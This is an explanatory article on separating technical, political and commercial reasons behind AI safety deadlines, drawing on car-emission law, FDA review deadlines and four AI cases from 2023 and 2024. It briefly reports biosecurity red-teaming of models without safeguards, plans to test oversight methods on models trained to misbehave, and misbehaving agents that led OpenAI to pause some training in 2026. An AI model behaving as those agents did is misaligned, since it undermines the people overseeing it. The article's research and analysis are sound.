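# Technical and political reasons behind AI safety commitments and deadlines

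## How to tell a technical reason for a deadline from a political one

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies and the governments that regulate them often attach a length of time or a date to the limits they place on AI. An open letter in 2023 asked developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model may help improve its successors. The European Union has moved the start of its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027. Sometimes engineers set such a figure by working out how long a safeguard takes to build or a test takes to run. In other cases a negotiator picked it because the other side would sign, or an official counted back from an election. Most deadlines have both technical and political reasons behind them, and it is difficult to find out which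 reason determined which part.

A commitment is a developer's public promise to do or not do something, such as letting outside testers examine every new model before release. It may or may not include a date or a penalty. A calendar deadline starts or ends a limit or duty on a fixed day, regardless of what anyone has achieved by then. The December 2027 deadline in the European rules is an example. A condition-based limit has no fixed end date and lifts only when a stated result is achieved. If a developer keeps a model off the market until expert testers can no longer trick it into explaining how to make a weapon, the limit may last a week or two years.

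A technical reason for a limit is based on what systems can do, or on how long it takes to build, test or secure something ("our testers need eight weeks to measure this model's hacking skills"). A political reason is based on what voters, officials, allies or rival states will accept or demand at a given time, as when a minister wants an AI bill passed before parliament dissolves. A commercial reason comes from a company's revenue, costs, computing capacity, investors or competitive position. A firm that postpones a launch because it lacks the chips to serve its customers has a commercial reason, even if it presents the delay as caution. Commercial delays are so easily mistaken for technical ones partly because a chip shortage is a physical fact.

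### Acting, choosing a date and choosing a day to announce it

An announcement involves three decisions, each of which can have its own reason: whether to act, what date to start or stop, and when to tell the public. Suppose a developer holds back a new model for a technical reason, having discovered that it can break into corporate networks. It sets the delay at ninety days for a commercial reason, because its board will not tolerate a longer gap in revenue. It then publishes the news on the eve of an international summit where its chief executive is due to speak. A critic who concludes from the summit that the danger is invented is using evidence about the timing of the announcement to judge the decision to hold the model back. The company's defenders make a similar mistake when they cite the model's ability to break into networks to justify the length of the delay.

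Political timing is weak evidence against a technical claim, because a scientist with a real finding will also publish it before a relevant vote if she can. The timing is a good reason to check the claim more carefully and to look for what the speaker left out, but the check has to examine the model and its behaviour.

Justifying a specific deadline takes more than a true technical claim. If attackers can get past a model's safeguards, that supports some delay. Justifying ninety days also requires knowing how long a repair would take, how likely it is to work, how much harm the delay would prevent, and what its downsides would be, including what competitors would release during it. Without that information, the same claim supports thirty days or a year about as well.

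### Six questions

Six questions help to pull the reasons apart. None of them settles a case alone.

1. Does the stated reason yield this number, rather than half or double it? Three rounds of testing at four weeks each give twelve weeks. "Time for society to adapt" fits six weeks and six years, so whoever chose the number must have got it elsewhere.
2. Would the date move if the technical facts moved? If the testers finish early and the limit stays, or finish late and it ends on time anyway, the testing did not set the date.
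3. Does the date coincide with an election, a summit, a share listing or a rival's launch? The AI calendar is crowded enough that nearly every date falls close to something. A coincidence counts for more when the proposer knew of the event in advance, and for a great deal more when the event moves and the deadline moves with it.
4. Does the proposal cost the proposer anything now? A promise to stop at some future level of danger is free on the day a company makes it.
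5. Can outsiders check it? They can check a published test score or a product's absence from the market. A promise about training runs inside a company's own data centres is much harder to verify without an inspector in the building.
6. Do technicians without a stake reach a similar date? In AI they are hard to find, because so many of the people who know enough to answer work for a developer, used to, or hold shares in one.

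A coincidence with a summit mostly helps explain why a deadline was announced on a particular day. What the proposer would give up and whether others can check the commitment help show whether the proposer is sincere, but a person can sincerely propose a date without having calculated it.

### Combining the answers

Probability theory has a simple way to add up clues of unequal strength. A likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing a clue if one explanation is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the rival explanation is true. One starts with the odds that seemed fair beforehand and multiplies them by the ratio for each clue in turn:

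odds after the clues = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

Suppose a developer proposes to hold back a model for ninety days. It may have chosen that period to fit its testing schedule, or for political or commercial reasons. This example starts by treating the two explanations as equally likely, with odds of 1 to 1. All the numbers in the table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Clue | Chance if testing set the date | Chance if politics or commerce set it | Ratio | Odds so far |
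|---|---|---|---|---|
| The published test plan adds up to about 90 days | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 3 to 1 |
| The announcement comes in the week before a summit | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Engineers with no stake estimate 80 to 100 days | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 7.5 to 1 |

Odds of 7.5 to 1 are a probability of about 88 per cent that testing set the date, even though the summit halved the odds. The result would be different if the last clue were an engineers' estimate of a full year. We can give that estimate invented chances of 0.1 under the testing explanation and 0.4 under the rival. The ratio then becomes 0.25, the odds fall to 0.375 to 1, and the probability drops to about 27 per cent.

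Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the clues are independent under each explanation. If the engineers based their estimate on the company's own test plan, their agreement adds almost no evidence, and its ratio should be close to 1. The same problem often arises when several commentators repeat a figure from the same press release. The method also doesn't specify how to choose the chances in the table. It is useful mostly because people who disagree have to state which clue they disagree about.

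### Cost as evidence of sincerity

Economists have long studied the question about cost. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence asked how an employer can tell which applicants are able when all of them claim to be. He showed that a degree can be evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that able people find it easier to obtain than others do. A costly signal works because sending it would be too costly for someone who didn't mean it, so an act that is equally costly for everyone can't separate the sincere from the rest. James Fearon applied the idea to international relations in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) and distinguished two ways for a state to show that it is serious. It can sink costs by spending money or moving troops now, whatever happens later, or it can tie its hands, for instance with a public pledge that will embarrass its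 leaders if they back down.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this literature to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). They count a developer's public promise to test its models as tying hands, and large spending on test facilities as a sunk cost. They add costs paid in instalments, such as continuing checks on how AI chips are used, and upfront costs that a developer can partly recover, such as work on models whose reasoning people can follow. One of their examples is Anthropic, which held back its first Claude model in 2022 and so gave up the chance to be early to a market that another company's chatbot then opened.

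A sacrifice is a useful signal only if the proposer actually bears it. A company short of computing capacity loses little by postponing a launch, and a company that is behind in the race may gain from a pause that binds everyone, so the same proposal can be a large sacrifice for the leader and almost none for a competitor. Even a large sacrifice is evidence only that the proposer believes in the danger, not that sixty days, rather than twenty or two hundred, is the right amount of time to spend on it.

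### A case with a known outcome: the American car-emission limits of 1970

In the Clean Air Act amendments of December 31, 1970, Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) in exhaust by at least 90 per cent from the 1970 limits, starting with 1975 models. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the new limits at 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, which a car had to meet for 50,000 miles.

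The size of the cut had a rough technical basis. Federal scientists started from the pollution levels they thought safe in cities and worked out the reduction in exhaust needed to reach them. The Nixon administration had aimed for similar reductions by 1980, but Senator Edmund Muskie, the bill's main sponsor, brought the date forward by five years. Muskie was a likely opponent of Nixon in the 1972 election, and millions of Americans had joined the first Earth Day demonstrations in April 1970. Judged by the first three questions, the 90 per cent cut is fairly well supported as a technical choice and the 1975 date is poorly supported, although Congress did make some provision for changing the date if the facts required it. It asked the National Academy of Sciences, an independent body that advises the government, to study whether the limits were feasible. It also allowed the EPA's head to suspend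 them for one year if effective technology was not available, the companies had tried in good faith and the public interest required it.

Legislators were open about choosing a date ahead of the technology. They called the limits "drastic medicine" meant to "force the state of the art", as quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). They had some reason to be impatient. In 1967 the secretary of health, education and welfare had told Congress that the technology tended to "meander along" until regulation gave it a pull, and in 1969 the Justice Department had sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls.

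The first test came in 1972, when five manufacturers applied for the one-year suspension. The Academy had reported on January 1 that the necessary technology "is not available at this time". It added that the larger manufacturers might possibly qualify all the same, provided that drivers could replace worn-out catalysts, that regulators averaged emissions across the cars coming off the line, and that petrol with very little lead was generally on sale. (A catalytic converter passes exhaust over a metal that turns pollutants into harmless gases; lead ruins the metal.) William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's administrator, had data on about 500 test cars. Only one had met both limits in actual tests, and none had run 50,000 miles. He refused the suspension anyway, on the strength of a prediction:

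emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The result depended on the last term. For Ford's cars, the EPA used factors of 0.80 for hydrocarbons and 0.83 for carbon monoxide, which assumes that the cars would get cleaner with age. The Academy had used 2.5. If a car emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons at 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor would give 0.24, well under the limit, while the Academy's would give 0.75, nearly double the limit. For General Motors, which had barely tested the best type of catalyst, EPA staff took exhaust readings from cars without converters and calculated how a converter tested mainly on Fords would have changed them.

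The carmakers took the EPA to the federal appeals court in Washington. They had an obvious commercial interest in calling the limits impossible, but the Academy, which had no such interest, agreed with them on the narrow question of what technology existed in 1972. Judge Leventhal, writing for the majority, found that the EPA had not explained its assumptions or estimated the error in its prediction. He also disagreed with an EPA official who had argued at the hearings that it was safer to refuse a suspension, because the agency could still relax the limits later if the technology failed to arrive, but could not undo a needless suspension. Leventhal thought a late relaxation would hurt whichever company had prepared best, probably Ford, which would by then have tooled up to build cleaner cars that drove worse. He thought a one-year delay would do little harm to the air, because the Academy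 estimated that the 1974 limits already cut hydrocarbons by 80 per cent and carbon monoxide by 69 per cent compared with uncontrolled cars. The court sent the decision back to the EPA and gave it sixty days.

The threat behind the deadline was also weaker than it looked. In theory, the EPA could have shut down the industry in 1975. The judges observed that about one American job in seven depended on car production and that the agency would never use that power. Muskie had told the Senate that Congress would step in first. The deadline therefore put the burden on the carmakers, while Congress kept the option of backing out. But compliance with the limits could be checked. Anyone with the official test procedure could measure grams per mile, so the dispute ended up being about deterioration factors and lead in petrol instead of motives.

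In the EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973), issued on April 11, Ruckelshaus granted the extra year and set interim limits of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide, with stricter ones for California. Carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most of their 1975 models, so the device arrived in the year Congress had named, but it had to meet only the interim limits. Congress and the EPA then postponed the full limits again, to 1978. On June 27, 1975, at the opening of the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975), the press office announced that President Ford wanted to keep the existing limits until 1981.

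The documents behind Ford's request show all three decisions. The White House (1975) had a new technical argument, that converters might themselves emit sulphuric acid. The president's message set it beside economic and political aims: a 40 per cent gain in fuel efficiency by 1980, cheaper cars, and jobs in the car industry. In a staff memorandum in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, his advisers judged when to speak by the bills' progress through Congress. They wrote that the best chance to draw attention to the trade-offs would come when the full House committee and the Senate took up the bills. The worry about acid could have been entirely sound without being the reason for choosing 1981.

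In 1977, Congress set new deadlines for the car emission limits. The original hydrocarbon limit took effect with 1980 models, five years late. The carbon monoxide limit took effect with 1981 models, six years late and with waivers for some cars.

Muskie's deadline was wrong as a forecast, and the Academy's engineers had been closer to the truth than the senators. But neutral technicians estimate how long a job will take at some assumed level of effort, and Muskie was trying to change the effort. By the winter of 1972–73 Honda had an engine that passed the 1975 limits in EPA tests without a catalyst, which suggests that the technology was "not available" partly because of what Detroit had chosen to work on. We can't know whether converters would have come as soon with a 1980 deadline. A poor answer to the sixth question can therefore mean that whoever set the date didn't know the facts, or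 that they meant to change them.

This defence applies to AI within limits, because a deadline can force a developer to produce new technology only if missing it is worse for the developer than meeting it. A carmaker that missed the date could not, on paper, sell its cars, so the pressure fell on the company that had to do the engineering. When a restriction on an AI model expires on a set day, the developer may release the model even if its safeguards are unfinished, so the date puts no such pressure on it.

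### What a fixed date does to expert judgement

The law in the emissions case also set a shorter deadline, giving the EPA sixty days to rule on an application for suspension. Volvo applied first, on March 13, 1972, and Ruckelshaus decided on May 12, the sixtieth day. The technical appendix describing his methods followed eleven weeks later, after the lawsuits had begun. The carmakers had no chance to challenge those methods before the ruling. Chief Judge Bazelon, who agreed with the result but not with Leventhal's reasoning, thought that perhaps thirty more days for such a challenge would have caused less delay than the months of litigation that followed. Ruckelshaus's second decision, in April 1973, also came on the last day of the sixty that the court had allowed.

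Drug approval offers a much larger sample than one agency's two decisions. Reviews at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit until 1992, when Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Under the act, pharmaceutical companies pay for extra reviewers and the agency aims to finish 90 per cent of reviews on time. The target was six months for priority drugs (those that treat a condition with no good alternative or improve markedly on existing drugs) and twelve months for the rest, reduced to ten after 1997. A 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Daniel Carpenter, Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs that it approved earlier or later. According to the Harvard Gazette (2008), they found many approvals "right up against the deadline". Manufacturers and regulators were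 more likely to later withdraw the drugs approved just before a deadline for safety reasons or to change their labels.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with a longer run of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which covered all 1,034 new drug molecules the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they calculated the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved. For priority drugs under the six-month rule, that chance was eight times as high in month six as in month four, and by month eight it had fallen almost twelvefold. Before the act, the chance of approval in month six had been unusually low. For ordinary drugs, the increase came in month twelve when the deadline was twelve months. It came in month ten after the deadline changed to ten months, although the drop afterwards was less clear.

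This is the second of the six questions that can be answered with numbers. The timing of drug approvals changed with the rule in 1997, although the chemistry of new drugs did not. The same check would work on any fixed waiting period for AI models. If evaluators reached most of their favourable verdicts in the last few days of a sixty-day limit, and still did so in the last few days when the limit was ninety, the limit would be shaping the verdicts.

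Carpenter and colleagues studied safety using 337 drugs from after the act, adjusting for the disease, the drug's priority and novelty, and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label, and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal on safety grounds. They also had 1.5 times the odds of having a particular dosage discontinued, but chance could explain that difference. Advisory committee records suggested that hurry harms the end of the review, when officials settle warnings and plans to manage risk. The incentives make this plausible, because Congress can see a missed deadline at once and cut the agency's money, while the harm from a poor decision emerges over years and may never be traced to it.

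Three FDA staff members, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, disputed the original study and its data in a 2008 letter. Two of them later contributed to *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), which examined more than 200 drugs submitted since November 1997 and launched before 2010. It concluded that reviewers could not have foreseen most of the safety problems behind these warnings and withdrawals from the information they had. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the study found that closeness to the deadline predicted neither warnings nor withdrawals.

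The FDA researchers have a stake in the answer, so their data deserve scrutiny, but that stake alone doesn't discredit their findings. Their sample leaves out the first five years of the deadlines and contains only 11 withdrawals and 30 new boxed warnings, few enough that the study could miss a real effect. Carpenter's ratio of 6.9 also rests on a small number of withdrawals and could shrink a good deal if a handful of drugs changed category. Another possible explanation for the safety problems is that difficult drugs take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, and no statistical adjustment can fully rule this out. It seems well established that approvals pile up before deadlines. The pileup probably also made drugs less safe, but that is contested.

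Deadlines that no law created provide some independent support. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea grant 18.6 per cent of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also surged at the ends of months and before national holidays (Thanksgiving in America, Lunar New Year in Asia). None of these agencies is formally accountable for its year-end total, and the FDA's own reporting year ends in September. The researchers attribute the pattern to officials wanting to finish outstanding work before the new year. Drugs approved in the rush periods later had more reported side effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, and did not appear to be more complex than other drugs.

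Neither set of findings shows that the FDA would do better without deadlines. KFF Health News, in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, cited a fall in average review times from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, and patients who would have died waiting do not appear in databases of side effects. The fees also paid for more reviewers, so the deadlines were not the only reason reviews got faster. Cohen and colleagues estimate, in a calculation they describe as rough, that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They concede that if regulators are too strict in general, even a hasty approval might do more good than harm. They suggest keeping the deadlines but holding some of the drugs approved in the busiest weeks for a second review before final approval.

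## Dated warnings of 2023 and 2024: six months, four years, eighteen months

Unlike the 1975 deadline for cleaner cars, four periods that figured in the AI debate of 2023 and 2024 had no law behind them. Six months was the length of a halt proposed in an open letter. Two to three years was the horizon of a forecast, given at a Senate hearing, of what AI would be able to do. Four years was the target in a research announcement, and eighteen months was the time governments had left to act, according to a policy post. By November 2026, three of the four periods had run out.

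### A pause of at least six months

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came out on March 22, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology, wanted every AI developer to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more capable than GPT-4. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every major developer. If companies wouldn't agree quickly, the institute said, governments should impose a moratorium.

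During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit, strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also work with policymakers to set up new regulators, track large computing clusters, develop watermarks for AI output, write liability rules and secure public money for safety research.

Nothing in the letter connects this list to six months. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's staff conceded in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the governance work "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Their only argument about the length was that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. This is a reason not to pause for longer, but it doesn't suggest that six months would be enough. They also hoped that the pause would "channel the political will" for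 the slower work.

The institute's precedent was genetic engineering. Biologists called a halt to some recombinant DNA experiments in July 1974 and agreed on rules for resuming them seven months later, at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. The institute didn't claim to have based its figure on that interval, and in any case the biologists ended their halt because they had agreed on rules.

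Some critics thought the letter asked for too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, refused to sign for that reason and called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, other critics, including the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, argued that the letter ignored existing misuse of AI in favour of hypothetical threats.

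Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the letter came too early and didn't sign it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for a slowdown, he wrote that a pause "made little sense back then" because developers had no good use for the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He compared trying to learn from them how to align AI (make it reliably do what people intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

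His objection is reasonable for some kinds of safety research, but it doesn't apply to most of the letter's list. Legislators can set up a regulator or write liability rules without a dangerous model to experiment on. OpenAI's alignment researchers also disagreed with him, writing in July 2023 that they could use the models they already had to study many of the problems of controlling far more capable systems.

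No major developer had announced the requested pause by September 22, 2023, and no government had imposed one. Developers did adopt two weaker versions of the protocols. In July, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including to test their systems for security risks, and in September Anthropic adopted its first safety framework. The companies kept working while they wrote these rules, and a year later Anthropic acknowledged that the public had no way to verify whether any developer followed its own framework.

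The six months therefore look like a round number attached to a political request. The words "at least" allowed for a longer pause, but the institute didn't say who would decide that the protocols were good enough. Most people gave up nothing by signing, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, may have stood to gain, since he announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The page now lists 31,810 signatures, but they aren't independent estimates of the right length, because the institute's staff wrote the text after consulting a few experts, and the other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign.

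The institute later gave up fixed dates. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* of September 2025 asks for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. A limit based on conditions avoids the need to defend a particular number of months, but someone would have to decide how broad the consensus must be.

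### Two to three years to wider biological risk

On July 25, 2023, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that existing AI systems could supply some of the specialist knowledge needed for biological weapons, but "incompletely and unreliably" (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He said a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems of "2-3 years" later suggested a substantial risk that, without proper safeguards, AI "will be able to fill in all the missing pieces", which might make many more people capable of a large-scale attack.

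The testimony drew on a study that Anthropic described the next day in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Over six months, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information from an Anthropic model that lacked its public safeguards. The model sometimes answered at an expert level, though rarely in most areas. Larger models were more capable, and the researchers expected access to software tools to make them more so. They concluded that the risk might arrive in two to three years "rather than five or more". They judged the detailed findings too sensitive to publish, so outsiders couldn't check how they derived that estimate from the tests.

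Amodei did give the Senate the growth rates behind his general view of AI progress. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of training methods was doubling every year. These rates multiply:

yearly growth = growth in chips × growth in chip speed × growth in efficiency

This gives an increase of about 5.7 times a year at the slow end (2 × 1.4 × 2) and 20 times a year at the fast end (5 × 2 × 2). The total increase would be between 32-fold and 400-fold after two years, and between about 180-fold and 8,000-fold after three. It was therefore safe to predict much better models. But to date the biological risk, Amodei also needed to know how large an increase would take a model from unreliable hints to complete guidance. The testimony contains no estimate of that, so his two to three years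 was an expert judgement about a real trend.

He openly gave political reasons for stressing this risk. He said Congress already had proposals on short-term problems such as privacy and bias, while losing control of AI was too abstract and distant to make policy about directly. The forecast could be sincere and technical even though he chose the topic to suit his audience. Making the forecast did Anthropic little harm, but he also recommended mandatory safety tests for new models and admitted that the tests might slow the whole industry.

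The forecast period ran from July 2025 to July 2026. On written tests, the models improved about as much as he had expected. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that AI systems were mostly below expert level on biology benchmarks in early 2023 and later clearly passed it on most of them. Evidence about people using the models was more mixed. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave novices some help in planning weapons-related tasks, but the best plan still contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In May 2025, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

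### The laboratory trial of novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models' knowledge helps beginners at a laboratory bench. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025, about two years after the testimony.

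Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus that isn't known to cause disease, and measure RNA. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

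The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). The table compares the results with what the researchers assumed when planning the trial and with forecasts by subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events).

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Central tasks, planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
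| Central tasks, outside forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Central tasks, result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Growing cells, result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to roughly 12 per cent. The advantage in growing cells narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it could also be due to chance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

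Records of participants' activity help explain the modest benefit. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. People who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos are better than text at showing how to handle cells.

This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 had not turned ordinary novices into capable virologists, but it doesn't settle Amodei's forecast. The trial provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and the researchers say the results shouldn't serve as a worst-case estimate. People with some university biology may benefit more than beginners because they can ask better questions and spot errors, according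 to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). AI also helps novices much more with digital tasks than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), cited in the same review, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it on eight sets of digital tasks.

The third year of the forecast is harder to judge, because nobody had published a similar trial with the models of 2026. For its *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, the American developer Reflection tested only whether its model helped a novice write a plan. It said that its laboratory trials of more capable models were at an early stage. The forecast was about right on knowledge. Its more alarming part, that many more people would be able to carry out an attack, hadn't come true for beginners after two years and was still untested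 after three. The absence of an attack is weak evidence either way, since Amodei was describing what might happen without safeguards and developers had by then added some.

### Four years to align superintelligence

Three weeks before the hearing, on July 5, 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* set a deadline for the company's own research. It announced a team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, that would "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power the company had "secured to date", over the same four years.

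They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then to run it on huge amounts of computing power to do the rest. This required a way to train models on tasks that people can't easily judge, methods for finding bad behaviour in the result, and a trial of those methods on models that the team had deliberately trained to misbehave. The announcement didn't say how long any of these steps would take. The only other timeframe it gave was for superintelligence, which the company believed "could arrive this decade". Success by July 2027 would leave two and a half years before the decade ended, so the four years were probably the time the team thought it had, not an estimate of how long the work would take.

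OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said it might fail. It also set the team a demanding test, which was to convince other researchers that it had solved the problem. The announcement was also a recruitment notice, and a bold date probably helped attract applicants.

The computing power was the part of the promise that could have been a costly signal, because any chip the team used couldn't train or run a product. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quoted Leike as saying that 20 per cent was "not a small amount". But the team lasted only ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining 25 or so staff to other work. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

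Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received close to 20 per cent and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Several said that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned, but another said that it went back to the team's beginning. All of them spoke anonymously, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. The general account is believable because Leike had complained of a shortage under his own name, but outsiders have no figures to check it against.

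Even with figures, they would have had trouble, because OpenAI never defined the promise. One of Kahn's sources said that the team didn't know whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the last year. The difference is large when a company is growing. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year (an invented rate), 5 per cent of the 2023 amount would be only about 0.6 per cent of the total by the fourth year, and 20 per cent would be 2.5 per cent. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing for three years without breaking its word.

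The four-year deadline was July 2027, so it had not yet passed in November 2026. By then the team had been disbanded and both its leaders had left, and the misbehaving agents that led OpenAI to pause some of its training in 2026 suggest that the problem was still unsolved. OpenAI has since paid for some research elsewhere. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million grant to a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. The team ended after a dispute over resources and the departure of the people who had made the promise. Nothing in the record suggests that OpenAI disbanded it because of a technical finding about how long alignment would take.

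### Eighteen months for governments to act

On October 31, 2024, five days before the American presidential election, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* stated, "Governments should urgently take action on AI policy in the next eighteen months." That period ended in April 2026.

Anthropic supported its warning with test scores. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, the best result it cited rose from 1.96 per cent in October 2023 to 49 per cent a year later. On the hardest section of GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, scores rose from 38.8 per cent in November 2023 to 77.3 per cent in September 2024, while human experts scored 81.2 per cent. The company also cited its 2023 warning of serious risks within two to three years and said it was now "substantially closer" to them.

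These scores are evidence of fast progress, but the eighteen-month figure doesn't follow from them. If the GPQA trend had continued in a straight line, models would have matched the experts in about one month. On the same assumption, they would have reached a perfect score on SWE-bench in about thirteen months. Neither result is the point at which a model becomes dangerous, and Anthropic itself said that models' contribution to biological and similar threats was "still relatively small", though growing rapidly.

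The eighteen months make more sense as an update of the 2023 forecast, since they ended in April 2026, near the end of the period Amodei had given the Senate. Anthropic didn't explain the length that way or link it to the political calendar, although the period included the start of a new Congress and ended before the November 2026 midterms. The vote five days later may explain the day of publication, but there is no sign that it determined the length of the period.

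Anthropic wanted governments to require developers to publish safety frameworks like the one it already had. It would have given up little under such a law, while its competitors would have had more to change. That gives the company a commercial reason to favour this kind of law, but doesn't make the law a bad idea.

Two American states passed laws in time. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, and exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. Amodei's 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes both as transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. A similar bill in Illinois, SB 315, became law in July 2026, three months after the period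 ended. Congress had passed no comparable law by the end of the period. The European Union had passed its AI Act before Anthropic published its warning.

The deadline combined a forecast of when AI would become dangerous with a guess about how quickly governments could respond. If both were known, the last useful date for a law would follow from a subtraction:

latest date to pass the law = date the danger arrives − time until the law takes effect

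Amodei forecast in 2023 that the danger would arrive between July 2025 and July 2026. California's law took three months to come into force, so a similar law would have had to pass three months before the danger arrived, which means by some date between April 2025 and April 2026. New York's law took about a year, so the deadline for a law like it fell between July 2024 and July 2025. A law passed in April 2026 would therefore have been in time only if the danger arrived at the end of the forecast period and the law took effect as quickly as California's.

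Researchers can check the first half of such a deadline by testing models. By Amodei's account, the forecast was roughly right about hacking, because he regards Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, as proof of serious cyber risks. He wrote that biological risks "may soon follow", so by his own judgement they were arriving later than forecast.

The second half depends on whether lawmakers want a law as well as on how long it takes to draft and pass one. Anthropic had worried, correctly, that Congress would be too slow, and had suggested state laws as a backstop. In his 2026 essay Amodei still described the problem mainly as one of speed, citing the "several years" that Congress can take to act. But he also gave reasons why lawmakers might not have wanted to act sooner: most policymakers didn't yet believe that AI was unusual, and a law written before the risks were clear could have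 burdened companies without preventing much harm. California had a signed law twelve months after a veto, once its legislators accepted a weaker bill.

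## Company safety frameworks and Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

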